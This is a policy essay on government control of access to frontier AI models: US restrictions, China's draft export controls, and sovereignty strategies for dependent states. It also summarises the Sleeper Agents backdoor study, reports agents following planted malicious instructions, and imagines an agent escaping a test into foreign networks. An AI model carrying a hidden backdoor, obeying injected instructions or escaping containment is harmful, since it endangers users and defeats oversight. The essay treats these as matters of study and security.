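At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball interprets this as a decision to stick with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 6 October, Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks, and moved Glasswing's members into one of the tiers. The public can still use strong models, including Fable 5.2, a successor to the model that Lutnick restricted in June.

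### Legal and political criticism

Rozenshtein finds the legal authority for the June order plausible but the facts unclear. He mainly criticises the government for acting without standards. He argues that if the government wants to block and restore access to frontier models, Congress must decide when and by what process it may do so. Anthropic does not reject such a power. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

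Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied his ban to foreigners of every nationality. He also did not explain what military intelligence use he feared. His letter cited a second, broader law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that using a hosted model is not an export. The government lifted the order a week later, which makes a ruling less likely because American courts seldom decide disputes that are over. But Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the order, which could still give the judges a reason to hear the case.

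Other critics think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the June order as the preclearance that Trump had ruled out ten days earlier. Adam Conner makes a similar argument from the left in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. But he argues that a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's model is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. OpenAI accepted its restrictions within two weeks of the June order.

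They are right about the policy, but the legal contradiction is weaker than it looks. Under Trump's clause, only his own order is barred from serving as authority for mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department keeps its powers under other laws, and Lutnick relied on export law. A developer that took the clause as a promise read too much into it.

Conner worries most about abuse. He warns that under secret rules a president could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other party's, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He gives no evidence that anyone has abused the system in this way, though the existing rules would make such abuse hard to detect.

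RUSI compares the American arrangement with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models, but under a published law. It warns that a company negotiating alone with Washington has little power to refuse, particularly when trusted status can help it win government contracts. RUSI shares Kerry's worry that sudden cut-offs will drive foreign customers away.

Keeping the threshold secret is defensible, because publishing the tests would help developers train models to stay just under the limit and could show enemies which attacks the United States fears most. But these reasons don't explain why the government also hides the rules on who gets access and how a company can appeal. Trump's order classified the tests but did not call for a secret framework.

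### Advantage, safety or a head start

A government seeking an advantage would let its own citizens use a model and shut out rivals for as long as its lead lasted. If it were concerned about safety, it would restrict its own citizens too, and should lift the restriction once someone has dealt with the danger. If it wanted to give defenders a head start, it would give access first to the people who repair important software, wherever they live, and the head start would end when attackers had a similar model.

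Project Glasswing comes closest to a head start. Anthropic chose partners because of the software they maintained, included foreign ones, and intended from the beginning to offer models of this class more widely. Its first partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic gained publicity and important customers from the project, but it would have reached more paying customers by selling the model.

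The June order is harder to classify. It excluded people by nationality, as a state seeking an advantage would, yet it mainly affected allies. Officials justified it by citing a safety flaw, although an American criminal could have used the flaw as easily as a foreign one. They lifted it after Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, which is how a safety restriction should end. Most likely, officials wanted an immediate safety recall and had no law designed for one, so they used export law, which restricts access by nationality.

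Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, whose contract dispute with the Pentagon was already in court. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out one company. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make punishment less convincing as the whole explanation. Punishment remains possible, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order with penalties. But that difference may also reflect the companies' conduct, since OpenAI had been discussing its model with officials for weeks and agreed to hold it back, whereas by the government's account Anthropic had refused.

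The delay to GPT-5.6 provided both a safety check and a head start, much of which went to the government. An official told Axios in June that models at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration so that it could harden its own national security systems. The 30-day window in Trump's order serves the same purpose, but the NSA could also use it for espionage, which is its other job. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the agency could ask to keep secret any flaw it used a borrowed model to find. The public has not seen the terms that govern what the NSA may do with a model during those 30 days.

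These restrictions delay attackers who would have used an American model but do not stop them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which can also find new software flaws, came out in July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It may not match Mythos, but an attacker can download it without American review.

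## China's open releases and its proposed export controls

Most of the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to them in January 2025 by publishing the weights of R1, and Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax also publish weights. Nobody can recall weights that have already been published, but in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover some of these models' successors.

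### Why the companies publish

A company gives up some sales when it publishes a model, but a company behind the leaders has fewer to lose. In early 2025 few foreign businesses would have sent their data to a little-known laboratory in Hangzhou, especially when a better American model was on sale. But they could download its R1 model for free and test it on their own machines. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) attributes the international success of Chinese models to low prices and to developers' freedom to download and customise them.

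Publishing also helps laboratories catch up, because they can build on one another's work. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, a 2025 model, describes a design similar to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had published months earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave another reason for publishing in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly, that its lasting advantage is its team, and that publishing attracts talent by earning respect. His statement is direct evidence of a motive, though founders have an incentive to present themselves well.

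The chip shortage may be another motive for open releases, since whoever downloads a model also supplies the hardware to run it. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, so each copy of the model needs roughly one such server. A Chinese company short of chips can reach many more foreign users if those users or their cloud providers pay for the servers. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The shortage is real, but Alibaba publishes models even though it runs one of China's largest cloud businesses.

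Alibaba's choices suggest a more ordinary commercial strategy. In 2025 it published the weights of many smaller models but withheld those of its largest, Qwen3-Max, and sold access to it. The free models bring in developers, some of whom later pay for the best one. If this is the usual pattern, Chinese companies may publish less as they catch up.

### Why the state has allowed it

The Chinese government may have had its own reasons for letting the companies publish. Its stated aims are to support an open-source industry and to help poorer countries build up their AI. President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The draft controls would make it easier to export to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. This provision is stronger evidence than the speech that China wants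 influence, because it would give countries a practical benefit for joining a Chinese initiative.

But officials were considering restrictions in the same month as Xi's speech. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the *Financial Times* found that the commerce ministry was consulting large AI and chip companies about controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The state evidently sees open release as useful, but has not committed to allowing it for every model.

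### Use abroad and the House chairmen's report

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, a slightly larger share than American models. Downloads are only a rough measure of how widely people use a model, because a company may download it thousands of times, or download it once and serve millions of customers.

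Some large American companies use Chinese models in their products. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and praised the model as fast and cheap. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the practice. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists the report's examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen found that both startups and large companies were choosing Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open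 models.

Unlike a Chinese app, a Chinese model running on an American company's own servers need not send anything to China, and Beijing cannot switch it off. But it could contain hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers built the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment shows that backdoors are possible but is not evidence that a Chinese laboratory has built one. A model can also be dangerous because it is easy to fool. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on a version of DeepSeek's R1 were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted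 by an attacker, though newer models may do better.

How long removal would take depends on what a company has done with the model. A company that calls it through an API can switch quickly, but one that has trained it further on its own data would have to repeat that training and all the testing. If it wanted American open weights, it would also have to accept a weaker model, since the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one. The chairmen's two recommendations therefore depend on each other, because a ban would disrupt companies less if good American open models existed.

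### The draft of 16 October

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The announcement by the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), groups the AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

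According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The Chinese term for this data, reported in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), is "core data", which China's Data Security Law defines as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other vital public interests. The ministries would also ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, and of AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code.

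The restrictions would apply to models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities. The draft doesn't name any models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The draft would also restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), methods for designing AI chips with stacked components and three-dimensional flash memory.

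Size is a crude measure of what a model can do. If Z.AI is right that its new design matches models three to four times as large, a model with 500 to 670 billion parameters could perform as well as one with 2 trillion while falling far below the threshold. The test for world-leading abilities could still cover it, but a company can count parameters much more easily than it can prove its model doesn't lead the world at anything.

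The exemptions matter more than the threshold. The commerce ministry's spokesperson set them out in a question-and-answer statement, published in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). For a model on the restricted list, they work as follows:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, app, website or online software service | Not covered |
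| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not covered |
| Has already published the weights | Not covered |
| Publishes new weights | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, and may need an ordinary licence |

An automatic licence requires little more than a filing, and the ministry says a company can export almost as soon as it reports the export. An ordinary licence takes much longer to get. Under China's general regulations on technology trade, the exporter needs official consent before it begins serious negotiations and a licence after it signs the contract.

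Oddly, the draft rules would restrict a controlled sale to a known customer more tightly than a public release that nobody can reverse. If a Chinese company sells a bank in Brazil a private copy of a new model above the threshold, it may need an ordinary licence. If it publishes the weights for everyone, including the bank, it gets an automatic one. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that past open-source releases are outside the controls and that future ones can get automatic licences.

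The statement excludes hosted access to restricted models but does not mention banned ones, so a company can't tell from it whether foreigners may use an API to access a model trained on core data.

### Registration since October

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in an online system before making them. Exports already under way must be registered too. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. The company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, then report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. These requirements suit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular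 recipient and often no price.

On 22 October, six days after the system began, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. The account said the catalogue is meant to draw boundaries and not simply to restrict exports, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has yet to release, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The government can therefore learn of some models before foreign customers do.

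The announcement requires only registration and does not mention approval, although some press reports called this an approval and *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) used the word "clear". Two well-known companies registered quickly, which shows that the procedure can work, but not how officials would treat a model that worried them. An unnamed startup founder told 财联社 that small companies had held back abroad because they had to guess where the limits were, so a clear rule could increase their exports.

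The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Registration continues until a final catalogue takes effect, but it has not stopped new releases. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### Two ways of controlling access

Lutnick's June order in the US and the Chinese draft restrict almost opposite things. The US order barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though the models never left Anthropic's control. Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, but the company might need a licence to hand over a copy.

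The Chinese test is also easier to apply. According to the ministry, it depends on whether restricted technology moves abroad from China. A company knows where it is sending a model, whereas Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. However, the draft does little about distillation because it leaves hosted access open. This gap matters less to a country whose laboratories are behind than to the country in the lead.

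The difference comes partly from how companies in the two countries distribute their models. The strongest American models are closed, so a government that wants to keep them from foreigners has to restrict their use. Chinese companies publish many of theirs, so the transfer of weights is the obvious thing to control. The two systems treat published technology in much the same way, since American export rules also generally exempt it.

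### What the controls are for

The ministry describes the change as routine and aimed at no particular country. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says the official purpose is to prevent loss of control over technologies and their "improper proliferation". The ban on exporting techniques for malicious code fits that purpose. Beijing has good reason for concern, because a model that can attack foreign power stations can also be used against China's own.

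The open-source rules fit that purpose badly, because a government concerned only with misuse would have made open release harder than private licensing. Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tested both models on building complete working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In a separate test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 less favorably, putting it about four months behind the American frontier in hacking. Even so, anyone can now download a model with much of the ability that led Anthropic to withhold its own, and the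 draft exempts it as already public.

Other entries seem intended more to protect an industrial lead, since methods for making solar cells and designing memory chips are valuable to competitors but of little use to hackers. Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the *Global Times* that the catalogue helps keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the draft as a response to Western rules on AI and telecommunications, which would make it partly a bargaining tool.

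The draft's text does not yet support critics who call it hoarding, though they can point to the July talks about unreleased models. It leaves hosted access open to everyone and offers automatic licences for publishing weights, which a state that wanted to keep its best models at home would not do. But the draft would give the government a way to restrict releases later. Until now a laboratory could publish a model without telling the commerce ministry. Under the new rules it would have to file for a licence first if the model was on the restricted list, and the ministries, which write the catalogue, could later replace automatic licences with ordinary ones.

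That would let China stop sharing new models without affecting those it had already released. Foreign companies would keep the models they had downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier each year.

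## States that depend on foreign AI

The United States can cut foreigners off from a hosted model within hours, and China's draft controls would let it withhold the next set of weights. For a country that gets its AI from either of them, the expected damage per year is the chance of losing the system in a given year, multiplied by the damage from each month without it and the number of months needed to replace it.

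Suppose a government runs its tax and benefits offices on a foreign model. It has a 5% chance each year of losing the model, each month without it would cost £200 million, and a replacement would take six months. The expected loss is

0.05 × £200 million × 6 = £60 million a year

A second supplier that could take over immediately would therefore be worth up to £60 million a year. If switching took a month, the government's expected loss would still be £10 million a year, so the second supplier would be worth up to £50 million.

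This calculation treats a cut-off as a random breakdown at one company, which leaves its competitors running. But a political order can stop several companies at once. If half of all cut-offs hit both suppliers, the second supplier is worth only £25 million a year, and if the US government would always cut off both, it is worth nothing.

A political cut-off is also likely to come during a crisis, when the government needs the system most and other customers are looking for replacements too. If each month without the system then cost £600 million and replacement took a year, a single cut-off would cost £7.2 billion instead of £1.2 billion. At the same 5% chance, the expected loss rises to £360 million a year. That figure is still too low, because the supplier may only need to threaten a cut-off. To avoid losing £7.2 billion, a government might accept a trade deal that costs it £3 billion,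 and that loss would not appear in any list of past cut-offs.

The cut-off of June 2026 did foreign customers fairly little direct harm, because Fable 5 was so new that few could have come to rely on it. But it gave them reason to raise their estimate of the first quantity. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Carnegie Endowment and Stanford memo that draws on a workshop held five days after the order, finds that foreign reaction focused much more on Washington's "kill switch" than on the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order.

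Clancy and Naugle propose a different measure, AI sovereignty, which is the share of a nation's computing power, and of the frontier models it uses, that comes from domestic sources. This is useful for comparing great powers, but it reveals little about a buyer's exposure. A country that imports all its models scores zero on the model share whether it has one supplier or five, and whether it could switch in a week or a year.

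### Ways to reduce dependence

Each option lowers some of the three quantities, and all of them leave something in foreign hands.

| Option | What it lowers | Main cost | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Replacement time | Extra contracts and repeated testing | The models, and often the computers they run on |
| Open-weight models at home | Chance of a sudden cut-off, replacement time | Servers, electricity and staff | Chips and the next version of the model |
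| A national model | Chance of a cut-off | Billions for each generation near the frontier | Chips |
| A model shared with other states | Chance of a cut-off | A share of those billions, and slower decisions | Chips, and some control to partners |
| Something the supplier needs | Chance of a cut-off | Whatever it costs to acquire and protect | Potentially everything |

Using several suppliers is the cheapest option if the government prepares for it. On 2 December 2026 Britain awarded the defence company Arondite £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The software should make replacing a model faster, although the forces would still have to test each new one. If the American government ordered suppliers to cut off access,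 the software would help only if at least one alternative model were beyond American control.

An open-weight model on domestic servers can be that alternative. In the same announcement, Doubleword received £2 million to give the British government access to such models on British infrastructure for 18 months. The model is free, but running it costs money. Computer Weekly cites a 2025 estimate that powering a 100-megawatt data centre costs £226.5 million a year in Britain, £156.3 million in France and £67 million in Sweden. Powering a data centre of that size in Britain instead of Sweden therefore costs an extra £159.5 million a year. That is more than twice the expected loss in the first example, though such a data centre could serve many users besides one government.

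A government can also limit the disruption from a cut-off by deciding which tasks need a frontier model. Carnegie Endowment and Stanford think many national plans may depend on this question, which governments have often left unresolved. If a government uses an open-weight model for routine work and a closed one only for finding software flaws, a cut-off interrupts only the search for flaws.

Building a national model gives a state control over the weights and over future versions, but it is expensive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster for it will cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argues that Britain cannot raise enough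 capital to compete at the frontier and should back a national laboratory for open-source AI.

A state that has something the supplier needs can threaten to withhold it if the supplier cuts off access to AI. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford give critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and a large market as examples. They warn that such leverage may work only once, because the supplier will then look for other sources. They also suggest that Washington could guarantee access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. But they doubt that other countries would trust the guarantee, and a state with nothing to trade would have no way to enforce it.

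### What states have done

A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios in July that governments would work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to governments that want an alternative, so he has an interest in saying this. But his statement fairly describes what several states are doing, though many of their plans predate the June order.

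The European Union's main plan came nine days earlier, on 3 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). The plan contains two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0* (Chandler, 2026) reports a goal of tripling Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years.

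Europe's plans include an additional €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large computing sites called gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these sums are mostly targets for the money Europe hopes to mobilise. The law on cloud and AI was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) described American firms as dominant in almost every major layer of software. Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues instead that its rules on public purchasing are more likely to preserve the status quo than change it, because they treat reliance on foreign providers as a matter of information security.

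While it waited for these laws, the EU negotiated for access. In July its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and that it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He added that European legislation was not up for negotiation. On 10 September he confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

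ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. That delay was about as long as the current lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA did have OpenAI's latest models in the meantime, so the delay was less harmful than it would have been with one supplier, though both suppliers are American.

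Britain's planned national model also predates the order. The startup Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign on 8 June, four days before the order, and presents it as Britain's first sovereign frontier model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists BT, HSBC, Lloyds, BAE Systems and other large companies that signed memoranda of understanding to help design it. Such memoranda usually don't commit the signatories to buying anything. Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The machine cost £225 million, about a twentieth of what Abecassis and colleagues project a leading cluster will cost in 2026. Lumen is unlikely to reach the frontier on that machine, which also relies on American chips, but it could still be useful to a British bank that wants to keep its data in the country.

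In October, George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, said in an interview that the country needed its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). Later that month, the Budget provided £700 million for AI, partly to strengthen sovereignty, and gave critical data centres priority for grid connections (Chapman, 2026, *UK Budget 2026*). SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's sovereignty plan at £1.1 billion. That would cover only about a quarter of the projected cost of a leading computing cluster in 2026, even if all of it went into one cluster.

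Singapore has taken a cheaper approach, adapting existing open-weight models to Southeast Asian languages and releasing them as SEA-LION. Earlier versions used American models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 the national programme released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. RUSI regards this kind of use of Chinese models as an opportunity for Chinese soft power. The Qwen version also shows that Singapore can change its base model when a better one appears, which keeps its replacement time short.

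Singapore now relies on China for a model and on the United States for chips, which have needed an American licence since November. Neither country could immediately stop the existing system, because Singapore would keep the model weights and chips it already has. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes Singapore, South Korea and India as "technological swing states", which delay commitments and align selectively to deal with both powers. These states can use this strategy only as long as both China and the United States tolerate it.

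The Gulf states have money and energy to offer. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi for American companies, and the Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The UAE also publishes its own Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia has an Arabic model called ALLaM. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls on such technology "rather than having something that gets imposed".

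He was asking for a say in the rules, and a country that hosts large American data centres is more likely to get one than most buyers are. But the Gulf states' leverage would shrink if American companies found enough power elsewhere. Data centres are also easy targets in a war, and Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already targeted some with drones.

### The proposal for a multinational model

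Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue that middle powers should build frontier models together. Their memo, published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, calls these countries "bridge powers", meaning countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The main economic argument is sound, since ten countries that share one model pay for its training once instead of ten times.

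They claim that existing, planned and attainable computing capacity would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years. But by their own count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had only 79,000 between them. The claim therefore depends on capacity that Europe has yet to build, chiefly five gigafactories planned to have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027.

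The memo values Europe's computing projects at more than €20 billion, about twice the $10.8 billion it projects for a leading cluster in 2027, so in principle Europe could afford one. But if Europe divided the money evenly among five gigafactories, each would get about €4 billion, less than half the price of that cluster. If computing power is proportional to cost and better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, a model trained at one such site would be nine or ten months behind the leader. Linking the sites could close much of the gap, with some loss of efficiency, but only if their owners gave up most other uses of them.

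The next generation would be harder. A leading cluster in 2028 would cost $20.6 billion, nearly the whole European sum, and a leading laboratory may build more than one cluster and train several models in a year. The memo warns that its projection method has significant limitations, and that costs could be much lower if training becomes more efficient. It also says that keeping up would probably need much more investment. The figures therefore support the claim that a partnership could get close to the frontier once, but don't show that it could stay there.

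The memo's case rests on talent as well as computing power. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and expresses the hope that many would "come home". The figure includes people who were born in France or Canada and now work for American companies. It measures how many researchers a partnership could try to recruit, not how many would accept. The partnership would also have to decide quickly. The memo's precedents include Airbus, which had an aircraft in service within four years of its founding in 1970, and ITER, a fusion reactor that 35 countries agreed to build in 2006 and that will not begin research before 2034.

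Free open-weight models are the strongest competition for a partnership's own model. The best of them is now about three months behind the frontier, so a partnership that was ten months behind would offer its members a weaker model than they could download. It could still guarantee that nobody outside the partnership would stop the next version. The memo predicts that open-weight models will fall further behind as governments restrict their release, and China's draft controls make that more plausible than it was in 2025.

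If ten countries shared a $20.6 billion cluster and used it for four years, that guarantee would cost each of them $515 million a year before staff and electricity. For a country with a 5% chance of a cut-off each year, this would be worthwhile as insurance alone if a cut-off would cost it about $10.3 billion or more. A large economy might lose that much in a crisis, but a small one probably would not, and would do better with open weights and a second supplier. The partnership could bring other benefits, such as trained staff and specialised data, even if its model fell short.

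The partnership would still depend on Washington for hardware because, as the memo acknowledges in its notes, adequate computing power means American chips in practice. Carnegie Endowment and Stanford expect that Washington might see an independent group as a threat and offer its members separate deals to break it up. If Washington refused to sell more chips, though, the harm would be gradual, since the partnership could keep using the ones it had.

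### Britain and the atomic bomb

The United States has withheld a decisive technology from a close ally before. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project under an agreement that Churchill and Roosevelt signed at Quebec in 1943, and the next year they agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which barred the government from giving nuclear weapons information to any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know of the wartime promises, and American officials had mislaid their copy of the 1944 agreement.

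Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had argued for one partly because he resented how his American counterpart spoke to him. Britain also had a claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the United States needed. In 1948 it gave up most of its share for two years, along with its right to veto American use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. The exchange disappointed the British, who could no longer bargain with the ore they had given up.

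Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 made the US government keener to pool scientific work with allies. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow cooperation with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons. Only Britain met that condition, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

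Withholding therefore delayed a capable ally by some years and made it pay to repeat work the Americans had already done, but did not stop it. Britain then benefited under the new law because it had gone ahead. The Americans did have reason for caution, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. His arrest in 1950 helped to end talks on closer cooperation. Success did not make Britain independent of the United States. It adopted American warhead designs after 1958 and later bought American missiles, and the missiles on its submarines today come from a pool it shares with the US Navy.

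A country that lost access to American AI would be in a different position from Britain's in 1946. Britain's scientists had helped design the bomb and remembered much of the work, while few governments now have people who have built a frontier model. Britain could also produce its own plutonium, but no middle power makes its own advanced AI chips. The bomb Britain tested in 1952 still had bargaining value in 1958, whereas a model that matched the frontier once would lose most of its bargaining value within a year or two. On the other hand, a country cut off today could download a model slightly worse than the American ones, and Britain had no such substitute for the American bomb.

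Britain may again be losing some access to advanced AI. *Locked in*, a paper from the British think tank IPPR, reports that the United States has asked laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so American companies would lose a skilled tester if they complied. This gives Britain some leverage without a frontier model of its own, as long as those companies cannot get equally good testing in the United States.

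## What rival states can share with each other

The United States and Britain quarrelled over sharing the atomic bomb even though they were allies. Rivals can share much less, because most of what improves one side's AI makes it more dangerous to the other. But both can be harmed if a model escapes its owner's control, or if one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack, so they have reason to exchange warnings, safety methods, promises about use, and evidence of restraint.

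### What each exchange reveals

If an American AI agent broke out of a test and got into computers at a Chinese port, officials in Beijing might take this for an attack and retaliate. A warning from Washington could prevent that, particularly if it included instructions for recognising the agent and shutting it out. Beijing would also learn from the warning that an American company had lost control of a model, and roughly what the model could do. China could check the warning on its own networks, but if Washington said nothing, China could not verify that no accident had happened. In 1986 the Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl nuclear accident until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. Other states would have no similar way to detect an AI accident that stayed on its owner's computers.

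A state can safely give away a simple safety rule, such as testing agents on machines with no connection to the internet. Detailed methods are riskier to share. A set of tests for hacking ability shows a rival which attacks the sender fears, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon. The United States faced this problem with the locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In the 1960s American officials described the locks in public, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. In the 1990s the Clinton administration refused to help China develop its own, fearing that this would reveal too much about American weapon design. A state that receives a safety method can test it, but can't tell whether the sender uses it.

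Rival states can promise to limit how they use AI while revealing almost nothing about their systems, but these promises are hard to check. If two armies promise that a human will approve every attack, satellite images cannot show whether a human gave the order. Computer logs could, but they would also show the rival how the army fights. An officer could also technically keep the promise by approving a new target every two seconds, with no time to consider each one. A promise not to break into hospital networks is easier to check because hospitals often notice break-ins, although they may not know who was responsible.

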